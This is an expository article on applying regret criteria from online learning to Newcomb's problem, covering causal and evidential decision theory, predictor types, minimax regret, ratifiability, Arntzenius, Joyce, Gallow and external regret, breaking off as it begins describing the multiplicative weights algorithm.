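# Regret criteria from online learning applied to Newcomb's problem

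## Newcomb's problem and how regret is measured

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a person whose choice someone else has already predicted. Decision theorists have argued over it since 1969 without settling it. Online learning is a field of computer science and statistics that studies repeated decisions of the same kind, with very few assumptions about the environment. Researchers in that field judge a learner by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what some other way of playing would have earned. Philosophers have also used regret to assess choices, and Frank Arntzenius has proposed that rational agents should not be able to foresee regretting theirs. The arithmetic of regret in Newcomb's problem is simple, but it is hard to define what a learner "would have earned" by playing differently, because the predictor's move is correlated with the learner's.

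The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print nine years later. A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the person and forecast the choice. If the predictor expected one-boxing, the million went into the opaque box; if the predictor expected two-boxing, the box stayed empty. The person knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know the forecast. There are four possible outcomes, with the standard payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also uses:

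| Choice | Opaque box empty (forecast: two-boxing) | Opaque box full (forecast: one-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

### Two arguments and two theories

The case for two-boxing compares the two options under each possible content of the opaque box. If the million is in the box, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it is better, by $1,000, in every possible state. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which option pays more. The friend would signal "take both" whatever was inside, so the chooser can follow the advice without waiting for it.

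The case for one-boxing compares the expected payoffs of people who make each choice. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds of chooser, one-boxers average $900,000. Two-boxers get the million only when the predictor is wrong, so they average $101,000. Anyone who wants money therefore seems to have every reason to take one box, which defenders of one-boxing call the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent favoured two boxes and 31 percent favoured one.

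Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Let q be the chooser's probability that the million is in the box. Neither act can change the contents, so CDT uses the same q for both. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of q, as in the dominance argument. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the idea in terms of interventions, in which something outside the situation sets the act. Whatever the act influences then adjusts, and everything else keeps the value it had. The forecast came before the act, so it does not change.

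Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best. Here the relevant figure is the average outcome given that the agent in fact performs the act, and the act may be a sign of things it does not cause. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices. One-boxing is then worth R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

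R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000,

which simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough.

That threshold is lower than many people expect. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were only 0.6. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts this, and notes that philosophers often discuss the problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes, and rises to 0.55 if the large prize is only ten times the small one. If the predictor is more accurate for one kind of chooser than the other, the two accuracies must add up to more than 1.001 with the original prizes. A predictor who correctly identifies 99 percent of two-boxers therefore needs to identify just over 1.1 percent of one-boxers.

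However, the EDT calculation must use the chooser's own probabilities, given everything the chooser knows, and these can differ from the predictor's accuracy rate. Neal shows this with a game-show story from the philosophical literature. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the box is empty before she chooses, and her choice gives her no further evidence. EDT now also recommends two-boxing, so the two theories disagree only when the choice is still evidence about what is in the box.

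### Rounds, payoffs and feedback

Online learning replaces the single choice with a long series of choices. Roth describes the standard protocol in *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*. At the start of each round, the learner uses what happened in earlier rounds to assign a probability to each available action. The environment, which Roth calls the adversary, then sets the result of every action for that round. Its choice may depend on the learner's past and current probabilities, and may be as unfavorable to the learner as possible. The learner then draws an action at random from the current probabilities and receives its result. Roth uses costs, but payoffs work equally well.

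Newcomb's problem has two actions, and the predictor is the environment. If the predictor fills the box, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it leaves the box empty, one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The probability p of one-boxing fully describes the learner's strategy for the round.

The protocol departs from the problem as philosophers usually pose it by letting the learner randomise. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses by chance, a restriction that Neal finds unmotivated. In online learning, the learner needs to randomise because an environment that can predict its next action can assign that action a high loss every time. Roth gives a sequence of losses on which the natural rule of playing whatever has done best so far picks the worse of two actions in every round. The randomness must also be private,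 meaning that the environment must set the losses before the draw and without access to it.

The other departure is repetition. Neal stipulates that only the money from one episode matters, so that nobody takes one box in one round to look like a one-boxer in later ones. Repeated rounds create that motive unless the learner ignores the future. Some models include such learners. For example, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that learn to choose the option with the highest reward in the present decision, regardless of its effect on later ones.

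What the learner sees after each round also matters. Under full-information feedback, it sees what every option would have paid given the boxes as filled. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses this version. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the payoff of the option it took. In Newcomb's problem, that payoff is enough to reveal what was in the opaque box, because both options include that box and the four possible payoffs are all different. A learner that knows the rules and receives $1,000,000 can therefore infer that two-boxing would have paid $1,001,000 from the same boxes. Many algorithms don't make this inference, though. They keep a running estimate for each option and update it only when they take that option, so the kind of feedback still matters for them.

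In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, only the chosen option has a reward. The other option's reward is undefined, which is a stronger claim than saying that the learner cannot see it. Full-information feedback, by contrast, relies on an assumption about what it means to say that an option "would have paid" some amount.

### Regret, in total and per round

Regret in general is a subtraction:

regret = what the comparator would have earned − what the learner earned.

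The comparator is the alternative course of play used to measure the learner's performance. It might be a single action repeated in every round, or a rule for revising the learner's choices. Regret is positive when the learner does worse than the comparator and negative when the learner does better.

Total earnings can be a misleading measure of a learner's skill in this protocol, because the environment may set payoffs high or low for reasons unrelated to that skill, and the payoffs need not follow a stable pattern that the learner could discover. A two-boxer whose opaque box is always empty earns $1,000 a round, while a one-boxer whose opaque box is always full earns $1,000,000. Regret, measured with the contents of the boxes taken as given, nevertheless ranks the two-boxer ahead, because the two-boxer has collected all the money available and the one-boxer has left $1,000 behind each round.

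Researchers usually divide regret by the number of rounds, because any learner makes mistakes while it is learning, and its total regret can keep growing even when it is doing well. A learner does well in this sense if its average regret per round approaches zero. Roth proves that, when regret is measured against the best single action, suitable algorithms keep total regret within a bound that grows like the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the total is ten times larger and the bound on the average is ten times smaller. If the learner instead loses a steady $1,000 a round against its comparator, its average regret stays at $1,000.

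A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round, of a specified kind, tends to zero. The formal definition in *Online Learning* (2019) also includes learners whose average ends up below zero. The name is a little misleading, since the learner's total regret may be large and growing. It is also incomplete without a comparator, because a learner's average regret can tend to zero against one comparator and be enormous against another. In Newcomb's problem, an average regret of $1,000 is the entire advantage that two-boxers claim, although it is only 0.1% of the large prize and would look negligible in many applications.

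### Three kinds of predictor

"The predictor is usually right" leaves open what the predictor knows, and in repeated play that makes a great deal of difference.

A predictor may base its forecast on the learner's choices in earlier rounds, for example by filling the box whenever the learner one-boxed in the round before. One-boxing against this predictor causes the next round's box to be full, so the learner gives up $1,000 now and gains $1,000,000 next round. A follower of CDT who cares about later rounds will therefore one-box in every round but the last. The usual dispute over whether to one-box remains only for learners that consider just the current round.

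A strategy-reading predictor knows the learner's current choice probabilities but not which choice will be drawn from them. If the learner one-boxes with probability 0.7, the predictor might use a separate draw to fill the box with probability 0.7. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use this version in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* because they think it is more realistic for AI systems, whose source code may reveal the probabilities while the draws remain unpredictable. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, add noise to the predictor, with a setting that ranges from pure guessing to an exact copy of the learner's probability. Even with an exact copy, the predictor is often wrong about the choice itself, and is right only half the time against a learner that one-boxes half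 the time.

Against a strategy-reading predictor, a learner that knows its own probabilities gets no further evidence about the box's contents from the draw. In Neal's example, half of a population one-boxes with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the halves apart predicts each person's more likely choice, and is right 80 percent of the time. Yet someone who knows they will one-box with probability 0.8 can deduce from that probability that the million is in the box, and it is there whether they end up taking one box or two.

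A choice-tracking predictor's forecasts match the choice actually made with some fixed accuracy. For example, it might be right in 90 rounds out of 100 about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, even when the learner chooses by tossing a coin. The accuracy R in the EDT calculation describes this predictor most directly, and Bell and colleagues observe that most versions of Newcomb's problem use this kind. Each option then has a fixed average payoff whatever the learner's probabilities, which at 90 percent accuracy is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. But this predictor does not fit the learning protocol. Roth's adversary may know the learner's probabilities but must commit before the draw, whereas here the contents of the box are correlated with the draw itself. A guarantee proved for the standard protocol covers record-reading and strategy-reading predictors but does not automatically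 extend to this one.

### What the comparison holds fixed

Suppose a learner one-boxes before a very accurate predictor and receives $1,000,000. If regret is calculated with the contents of the boxes held fixed, two-boxing would have paid $1,001,000, so the learner's regret is $1,000. If the calculation instead assumes that the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, two-boxing would have paid $1,000, so the regret is −$999,000. A learner that two-boxes and receives $1,000 has a regret of −$1,000 by the first calculation and $999,000 by the second.

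Both ways of measuring regret appear in the technical literature. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), which studies forecasts that influence the events they predict, defines regret with the events held fixed and contrasts this with earlier work in which the events respond to the comparator's forecast. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly distinguishes adding a different action to the actual history from replaying the episode from the beginning. Anyone who reports a learner's regret in Newcomb's problem has therefore assumed, knowingly or not, either that the boxes would stay as the predictor filled them if the learner chose differently, or that their contents could change.

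## Regret in a single decision

A person who meets the predictor only once has no average regret per round, but can still compare the chosen option with the alternative. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage based a decision rule, minimax regret, on that comparison. An option's regret in a given state of the world is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff there. Minimax regret selects the option whose worst regret across the possible states is smallest, and it needs no probabilities.

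With the contents of the opaque box as the states, Newcomb's problem gives this table:

| Choice | Regret if the box is empty | Regret if the box is full | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Two-boxing has no regret in either state, so minimax regret recommends it. This is the dominance argument in another form.

However, "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" also cover every possibility. If the forecast is right, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,000. If it is wrong, the one-boxer gets nothing and the two-boxer $1,001,000. The regrets then look quite different:

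| Choice | Regret if the forecast is right | Regret if the forecast is wrong | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | $999,000 | $0 | $999,000 |

If the two states are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", two-boxing no longer dominates. Minimax regret still favours two-boxing, whose maximum regret is $2,000 lower, but only because the rule ignores how likely each state is. If the predictor cannot be wrong, the second state drops out and minimax regret recommends one-boxing. One-boxing also has the lower expected regret whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent, the same threshold as in evidential decision theory. At 90 percent accuracy, the expected regret is $100,100 for one-boxing and $899,100 for two-boxing.

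The tables give different results because the first fixes the contents of the box, while the second fixes whether the forecast is right. In the second table's "right" column, the one-boxer therefore faces a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. A follower of CDT will object that a chooser cannot hold the correctness of the forecast fixed, because if the box is full, switching from one box to two makes a right forecast wrong.

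In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) uses a pair of baseball bets to show that Savage's way of calculating expected payoffs can support opposite choices depending on which list of states is used. CDT avoids this by using only states that determine how the outcomes depend causally on the acts. EDT avoids it by weighting payoffs by the probability of each state given each act, which makes the expected payoffs the same under any list.

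Expected regret does not become stable in the same way. With EDT's probabilities in the first table, the expected regret is still $1,000 for one-boxing and zero for two-boxing, although EDT prefers one-boxing. A full box adds $1,000,000 to both the one-boxer's payoff and the payoff it is compared with, so the million cancels when regret is calculated.

### Regret that one can foresee

Savage's regrets compare payoffs in a known state. Arntzenius is concerned with regret that an agent can see coming. His starting point, which he names Piaf's maxim after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien", is that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. He makes it precise with a principle he calls Desire Reflection:

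present desirability of X = expected future desirability of X.

Desire Reflection is modeled on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that a person's present credence, or degree of belief, in a claim should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. Desire Reflection allows tastes to change, so someone may enjoy bananas today and know that oranges will taste better tomorrow. It only rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that, tomorrow morning, one will want an orange for that lunch. People with such desires are easy to exploit, since they may pay ten cents today to change an order and another ten cents tomorrow to change it back.

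Arntzenius needs only a weaker version, Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids foreseeable reversals that come merely from learning new evidence. He supports it by imagining a friend who shares the chooser's initial beliefs and goals, has learned something more, and may give advice but not the information itself. Surely the chooser should follow the advice, he argues, and a better-informed future self is such a friend. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out a closely related argument that goes back to Nozick. It supports two-boxing in the same way as the friend who signals "take both", except that the adviser is the chooser's own better-informed self.

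To show that EDT violates the weak principle, Arntzenius shrinks the prizes. The transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is 90 percent reliable. For a chooser named Mary, EDT gives

one-boxing: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

two-boxing: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.

Mary types her choice into a computer an hour before anyone will act on it, and in the meantime she sees what is in the boxes. Arntzenius adds that she does not fully trust her memory of what she typed, so both options keep some probability. If the opaque box is empty, one-boxing is now worth $0 and two-boxing $1. If it holds $10, they are worth $10 and $11. Before she saw the boxes, Mary preferred one-boxing by $7, even though she was certain that she would soon prefer two-boxing by $1.

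The reversal arises because EDT uses conditional probabilities. Suppose Mary initially thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Her credence that the box holds $10 is then 0.5 overall, 0.9 conditional on one-boxing, and 0.1 conditional on two-boxing. Once she looks, all three become 1 or all three become 0, with equal chances, so each averages 0.5. New evidence can therefore shift her conditional credences, on average, in a direction she can predict, which cannot happen to her unconditional ones.

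CDT uses only the unconditional credence, so it values one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6 before Mary looks. After she looks, the values will be either 0 and 1 or 10 and 11, which again average to 5 and 6. Arntzenius extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance, provided the evidence arrives before the act and concerns the world before the act.

A defender of EDT can accept this arithmetic but reject the principle. Mary's preference changes because her choice is evidence about the box before she looks but not afterwards, and that difference matters in EDT. A one-boxer who follows EDT also need not regret the decision as soon as it is made, and Mary regrets hers only when she sees the boxes. Arntzenius grants in a footnote that learning only what one has decided need not change any of the conditional credences, so the values stay at 9 and 2.

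### A case where CDT leads to regret

Arntzenius then turns the maxim against CDT, with an example adapted from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but he would much rather stay alive. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01. But he believes that only a psychopath would be likely to press such a button, so his credence in being one is 0.9 given that he presses and 0 given that he does not.

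CDT initially values pushing at 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, which is more than the 0 for not pushing, so Johnny decides to push. Once he is sure he will push, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and the value of pushing falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. (Arntzenius prints −80, but the error does not affect the argument.) He now wishes he had decided otherwise. But if he decides not to push, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath, pushing is worth 10, and he regrets that decision too. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem do not have this regret, because learning that they will take both boxes does not make one-boxing look better.

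Arntzenius's remedy is to let Johnny deliberate gradually, following a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. When Johnny finds that pushing has the higher value, he raises his credence that he will push, but not all the way to certainty. Because pushing is some evidence that he is a psychopath, the value of pushing then falls. He keeps recalculating and adjusting until his credences stop changing. Arntzenius calls this deliberational decision theory, and he favours the version that uses CDT's values.

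Johnny's credences settle when pushing and not pushing are worth the same. If c is his credence that he is a psychopath, this requires

−100 × c + 10 × (1 − c) = 0,

so c = 1/11. Since only pushing is evidence of psychopathy, c is 0.9 times his credence in pushing, which must therefore be 10/99, or about 10 percent. Arntzenius prints 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but these figures do not fit the utilities he states. At 9/110, pushing would still be worth 1, and Johnny would continue to raise his credence.

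In Newcomb's problem, the same process leads to two-boxing. If p is the chooser's credence that they will one-box, two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 more than their current mix of inclinations. That advantage disappears only when p reaches zero.

Arntzenius uses a fixed-point theorem to show that settled credences exist whenever there are finitely many acts and states and the adjustments are continuous. If there are several such equilibria, he requires an ideally rational person to be in one that no other exceeds in utility. An example from Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* shows what this rule does. A fairy godmother predicts whether a traveller will go to Aleppo or Damascus and leaves a cake worth 10 in the predicted city. She is right 60 percent of the time about travellers to Aleppo and 90 percent of the time about travellers to Damascus. Certainty of going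 to Aleppo is an equilibrium worth 6, certainty of going to Damascus is one worth 9, and an 80 percent credence in Aleppo is one worth 5. Arntzenius's rule selects Damascus. The rule cannot select one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, however much one-boxers earn, because certainty of one-boxing is not an equilibrium.

Johnny's final credence of 10/99 in pushing is harder to interpret. It might mean that he hands the choice to a randomising device set to that probability. Arntzenius rejects this reading because people seldom have such a device, and because someone who did would face a different problem, with infinitely many settings to choose from. For him, a "mixed decision" is only the credences a person has about their own acts when deliberation ends. On this view, decision theory assesses those credences and does not determine which act is rational. Arntzenius calls the view odd and is not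 entirely happy with it.

### Ratifiability and mixed decisions

Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative once one is certain of having made it. None of Johnny's options is ratifiable. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to deal with Newcomb-like cases within his own evidential theory, according to Skyrms (1990) in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recounts that in the early 1980s, adding ratifiability to CDT as a condition became a popular way to handle cases like Johnny's.

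Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, defines the causal version of the test. The agent supposes that a choice is irrevocable, updates on that supposition, and then compares the causal expected utilities of all the options. For a 90 percent accurate Newcomb predictor and for Johnny, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Choice made | Its value once chosen | Value of the alternative then | Difference |
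|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Two-boxing | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Johnny pushes | −89 | 0 | −89 |
| Johnny does not push | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Only two-boxing passes this test. Swap regret applies a similar test to a learner's record, based on whether another choice would have paid more in the rounds where the learner made a given choice.

Arntzenius hoped that a mixed decision would pass where Johnny's other options fail. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this depends on what the predictor can foresee. In his example, a game-show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the contestant to leave, and box A also contains a $10 bonus. Suppose the host is a strategy-reading predictor, who knows only the contestant's probabilities. If the contestant chooses box A with probability 11/20, the host randomises,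 putting the $100 in A with probability 9/20. Each box then has an expected value of $55, as does any mixture of them, so the contestant has no reason to wish for a different decision.

If the host is instead a perfect choice-tracking predictor, the $100 is never in the box that the contestant opens. The same mixed decision earns only the $10 bonus, with probability 11/20, so it is worth $5.50. But a contestant who has settled on it gives 11/20 credence to the money being in B, and so still values either box on its own at $55. The contestant will therefore prefer taking either box outright to the mixed decision, but once they are certain to take one box, the other looks better, so no option is ratifiable.

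Plommer argues that Arntzenius's theory is wrong to value a mixed decision as an average of the values of its parts. Averaging fails when whatever determines the choice is correlated with whatever determines the payoff. Plommer compares this to a bet on the species of one of two brothers from an animal shelter, in which the other brother's species determines which side one must take. Each side looks fair on its own, but someone who must bet on "dog" when the other brother is a cat, and on "cat" when he is a dog, always loses. By the same reasoning, Johnny's mixed decision is worth 10/99 × (−89), or about −9, rather than 0, because he would push with probability 10/99 and would very probably be a psychopath if he did.

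One possible objection is that an inner coin toss could not be correlated with Johnny's mental health. Plommer answers that pushing as a result of the toss would then no longer be evidence of psychopathy, contrary to how Arntzenius set up the example. Plommer also mentions a simpler worry, though he does not rest his case on it. Any mixed decision has to end in pushing or not pushing, and whichever Johnny finds himself doing will give him a reason to regret it.

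Arntzenius can keep his theory if he limits it to credences, which Plommer thinks it gets right. But the theory was originally attractive because it offered Johnny an act he could perform without regret, and the limited version offers no such act.

### Whether regret makes a choice irrational

Joyce distinguishes two principles that might be drawn from Piaf's maxim. The strong principle forbids any choice that an agent knows she will regret upon making it. The weak principle forbids such a choice only if she has an alternative she would not regret. Both principles rule out one-boxing for an agent who assesses regret as CDT does, since she could two-box without regret. In Johnny's case, the strong principle rules out both options and the weak principle rules out neither.

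Joyce rejects the strong principle. He works through another of Egan's examples, in which a person has a gun aimed at a bad king. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them much more likely to shoot but also makes their hands tremble, so that they would miss. Hitting the king is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. At the start the person has a 30 percent credence in having the lesion, so shooting has an expected value of 4. If the person becomes sure of shooting, that credence rises to 75 percent and the expected value of shooting falls to −5. If the person becomes sure of refraining, the credence falls to 12.5 percent and shooting would have had an expected value of 7.5.

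Egan holds that CDT wrongly requires shooting here, but Joyce replies that CDT does not require any act this early in deliberation. On his account, CDT specifies how to evaluate the options at each moment, but a person should act on the evaluation only after taking in all the available evidence about what the acts would cause, including the evidence from noticing which act looks better. Deliberation then ends, much as in Arntzenius's theory, with a credence of one half in having the lesion and with both acts worth the same. The person may then do either and will regret it, which Joyce finds acceptable when no act is ratifiable. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, says explicitly that this is where he differs from Arntzenius.

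The equilibrium gives little guidance beyond that. If the person treats a growing inclination to shoot as evidence about the lesion, and keeps the probability of the lesion given each act fixed, deliberation ends with a 60 percent credence in shooting. If the person instead fixes the probability of shooting given the lesion and given its absence, it ends at 40 percent. Joyce leans towards the second method but admits he has no principled argument against the first. Plommer broadly accepts Joyce's position but adds that it is difficult to carry out. As soon as a person at equilibrium begins to act, the movement is evidence about what they will do, and this makes the other option look better.

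In *An immediate regret principle* (August 2025), the philosopher Alexander Pruss considers the principle that a decision is irrational if merely learning that one has made it makes it rational to regret not having decided otherwise. The principle supports two-boxing, because a one-boxer who learns of the decision has reason to regret leaving $1,000 behind, whereas a two-boxer has nothing to regret. Pruss then gives a counterexample that needs no remarkable predictor. Someone puts $1,000 in whichever of two opaque boxes they expect a friend not to take, and guesses right slightly more often than not. Once the friend picks either box, the other is more likely to hold the money. Pruss is inclined to conclude that the principle is false, rather than that both choices are irrational.

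He therefore tries a weaker principle: learning that one has made a decision *rationally* never makes regret rationally required. Both of the friend's options can then be neither rational nor irrational. In Newcomb's problem, the weaker principle still implies that one-boxing is not rational, but it no longer gives an argument for two-boxing.

Even Joyce's weak principle sometimes requires choosing an option that is certain to pay much less than the others. In a problem that Gallow takes from Skyrms, a person must choose one of three shells, and a perfect predictor has foreseen the choice. Shell F always has $1 under it. If the forecast was F, there is nothing under G and H. If the forecast was G or H, that shell has $9 under it and the other of those two has $10. Someone who takes G or H is certain to get $9 and to regret missing the $10, while someone who takes F gets $1 and has no regrets.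 The weak principle, like any rule that requires a ratifiable choice where one exists, therefore requires taking F.

### How much regret

The three shells suggest that the size of a regret should matter as well as its presence. Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, proposes a rule for choices between two options. For each option, the agent supposes that they have chosen it, updates on that, and subtracts the value of the alternative from the value of the option. The agent then takes the option with the larger difference. Pruss later found that David James Barnett had already proposed an equivalent rule, called graded ratifiability. A learning rule called regret matching also uses the sizes of regrets, but accumulates them over many rounds.

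The last column of the table above gives the differences. Two-boxing has +$1,000 and one-boxing −$1,000, so the rule recommends two-boxing. Johnny has −10 for not pushing the button and −89 for pushing it, so the rule recommends not pushing, which is the verdict many people want in his case. But graded regret does not always favour caution. With Joyce's numbers for the king, shooting has −5 and refraining −7.5, so the rule recommends shooting, whereas Egan holds that refraining is the only rational choice.

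Gallow reaches the same rule for decisions between two options by diagnosing what is wrong with CDT and EDT. A choice can be good news because it indicates that the chooser is already in a good situation, or because it indicates that the choice itself will improve the situation. In Gallow's view, EDT is wrong to count the first kind of news, which leads it to favor one-boxing, and CDT is wrong to ignore both kinds, since the chooser knows before deciding what each choice would indicate and could take it into account. Gallow counts only the news about improvement. In Newcomb's problem that news is always the same, because two-boxing adds the contents of the transparent box whatever the forecast was.

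Barnett and Gallow disagree about choices among three or more options. Comparing options two at a time can produce a circle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. According to Gallow, Barnett accepts such circular preferences. Gallow considers them irrational and discards the weakest comparison in the circle. In one of his examples the three margins are 115, 80 and 15, so the chooser should ignore the comparison with the margin of 15 and rank P first, then Q, then R. Pruss did not know how to extend the rule beyond two options and remained unsatisfied with it even after finding Barnett's paper.

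Gallow's method can also recommend a dominated option, one that pays less than some alternative in every state. Suppose a predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes she predicts the chooser will not point to. She is always right about people who point with their left hand and no better than chance about people who point with their right, but pointing with the right hand costs a small fee. For either box, pointing with the left hand pays slightly more whatever the predictor has done. Gallow still recommends the right hand, which gives an even chance of $100, and argues that most people would agree. So his support for two-boxing does not rest on a general rule against choosing dominated options.

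### Regretting an act and envying a disposition

When applied to Newcomb's problem, all of these rules concern whether the chooser will wish to have *acted* differently, given boxes that are already full or empty. A one-boxer may think this leaves out the regret that matters. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce imagines a conversation between Rachel, who took the $1,000 as CDT recommends, and Irene, who refused it and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse, and Rachel says she does, because the predictor would then have provided the million. Joyce writes that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice", since taking the $1,000 was right given the options Rachel had.

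Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, quotes this conversation in his essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* and rejects Rachel's answer. He holds that a rational person never envies anyone else's mere choice. He thinks it would be reasonable to envy someone's genes if the predictor rewarded people for their genes, or to complain if it paid only those who chose the last option in alphabetical order because it came last. But Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. So in Yudkowsky's view, Irene's only advantage is a choice that Rachel was also free to make, and Rachel should have made it.

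Rachel's regret about her act is −$1,000, calculated with the empty box held fixed, and her regret about her disposition is $999,000, calculated by letting the forecast change. Both figures are correct, and the dispute is about which one is relevant to the choice. Rachel's defence requires her to treat her disposition as settled and her act as still open. Yudkowsky denies that she can separate the two in this way, since the predictor responds only to the choice her disposition produces. His principle is demanding, though. Arntzenius describes a predictor who fills the box only for people who will leave the extra dollar even when they can see everything inside, and those people are richer purely because of what they choose.

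Causal decision theorists do agree with Yudkowsky that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast should do so, because the commitment then causes the box to be full. Rachel's wish to have been the refusing type is close to a wish that she had made such a commitment. She can wish this and still take both boxes, because nothing she commits to now can affect a forecast already made.

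## External regret and the best fixed choice in hindsight

A learner that has played many rounds has a record, and the simplest alternative to that record is to have made the same choice every time. External regret is the learner's shortfall against the best such constant choice. Let x_t(a) be what option a pays in round t, given the move the environment actually made, and let a_t be the option the learner took. After T rounds,

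external regret = max over a of [x_1(a) + … + x_T(a)] − [x_1(a_1) + … + x_T(a_T)].

The environment's moves are the same in both brackets. Researchers usually call external regret just "regret", as *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) notes.

The statistician James Hannan proved in 1957 that a player in a repeated game can bring average external regret down to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. This property is now called Hannan consistency. His method was to add random noise to each option's total payoff so far and choose the option with the highest result. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) reports that researchers in several fields discovered the main principles independently, and that each field had its own vocabulary for them until the mid-1990s.

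Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, explain why researchers compare a learner with the best fixed option in hindsight rather than with the more demanding best *sequence* of choices. Suppose that in every round the environment gives a reward of 1 for whichever of two options the learner is less likely to take, and nothing for the other. The learner can expect at most 1/2 a round, while the best sequence in hindsight gets 1 every time. No algorithm can avoid this gap, but some are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed option.

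### The value in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box in F of T rounds, and the learner one-boxes in N of them. With the contents held fixed, the totals are:

- two-boxing throughout: F × $1,000,000 + T × $1,000
- one-boxing throughout: F × $1,000,000
- the learner: F × $1,000,000 + (T − N) × $1,000.

The learner collects the contents of the opaque box in every round, whichever option it takes, so the millions are the same in all three lines. Two-boxing throughout is the best fixed choice, and

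external regret = N × $1,000.

This holds for any predictor and any pattern of full and empty boxes. With a perfect predictor, a constant one-boxer's regret equals a constant two-boxer's total earnings.

Average external regret is therefore $1,000 times the frequency of one-boxing, and it tends to zero only if that frequency does. A no-regret learner may still one-box occasionally forever. If it does so only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it will have one-boxed 100 times after 10,000 rounds, and its average regret will be $10. External regret cannot fall below zero here, because two-boxing pays more in every round, so the best fixed choice is also the best sequence of choices. In many other problems, a learner can get negative external regret by switching options at the right moments and beating every fixed choice.

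### Multiplicative weights

Anyone who knows the rules of Newcomb's problem can avoid external regret by two-boxing from the start. Learning algorithms are interesting because they don't need to know the rules. They start with a list of options and the range of possible payoffs, then adjust to the payoffs they observe.

The best-known such algorithm is multiplicative weights. The version with exponential factors, also called Hedge, needs full-information feedback. For Newcomb's problem, it runs as follows.

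1. Give each option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Once the boxes are open, divide what each option paid, or would have paid, by the payoff range of $1,001,000. This gives a score between 0 and 1 for each option.
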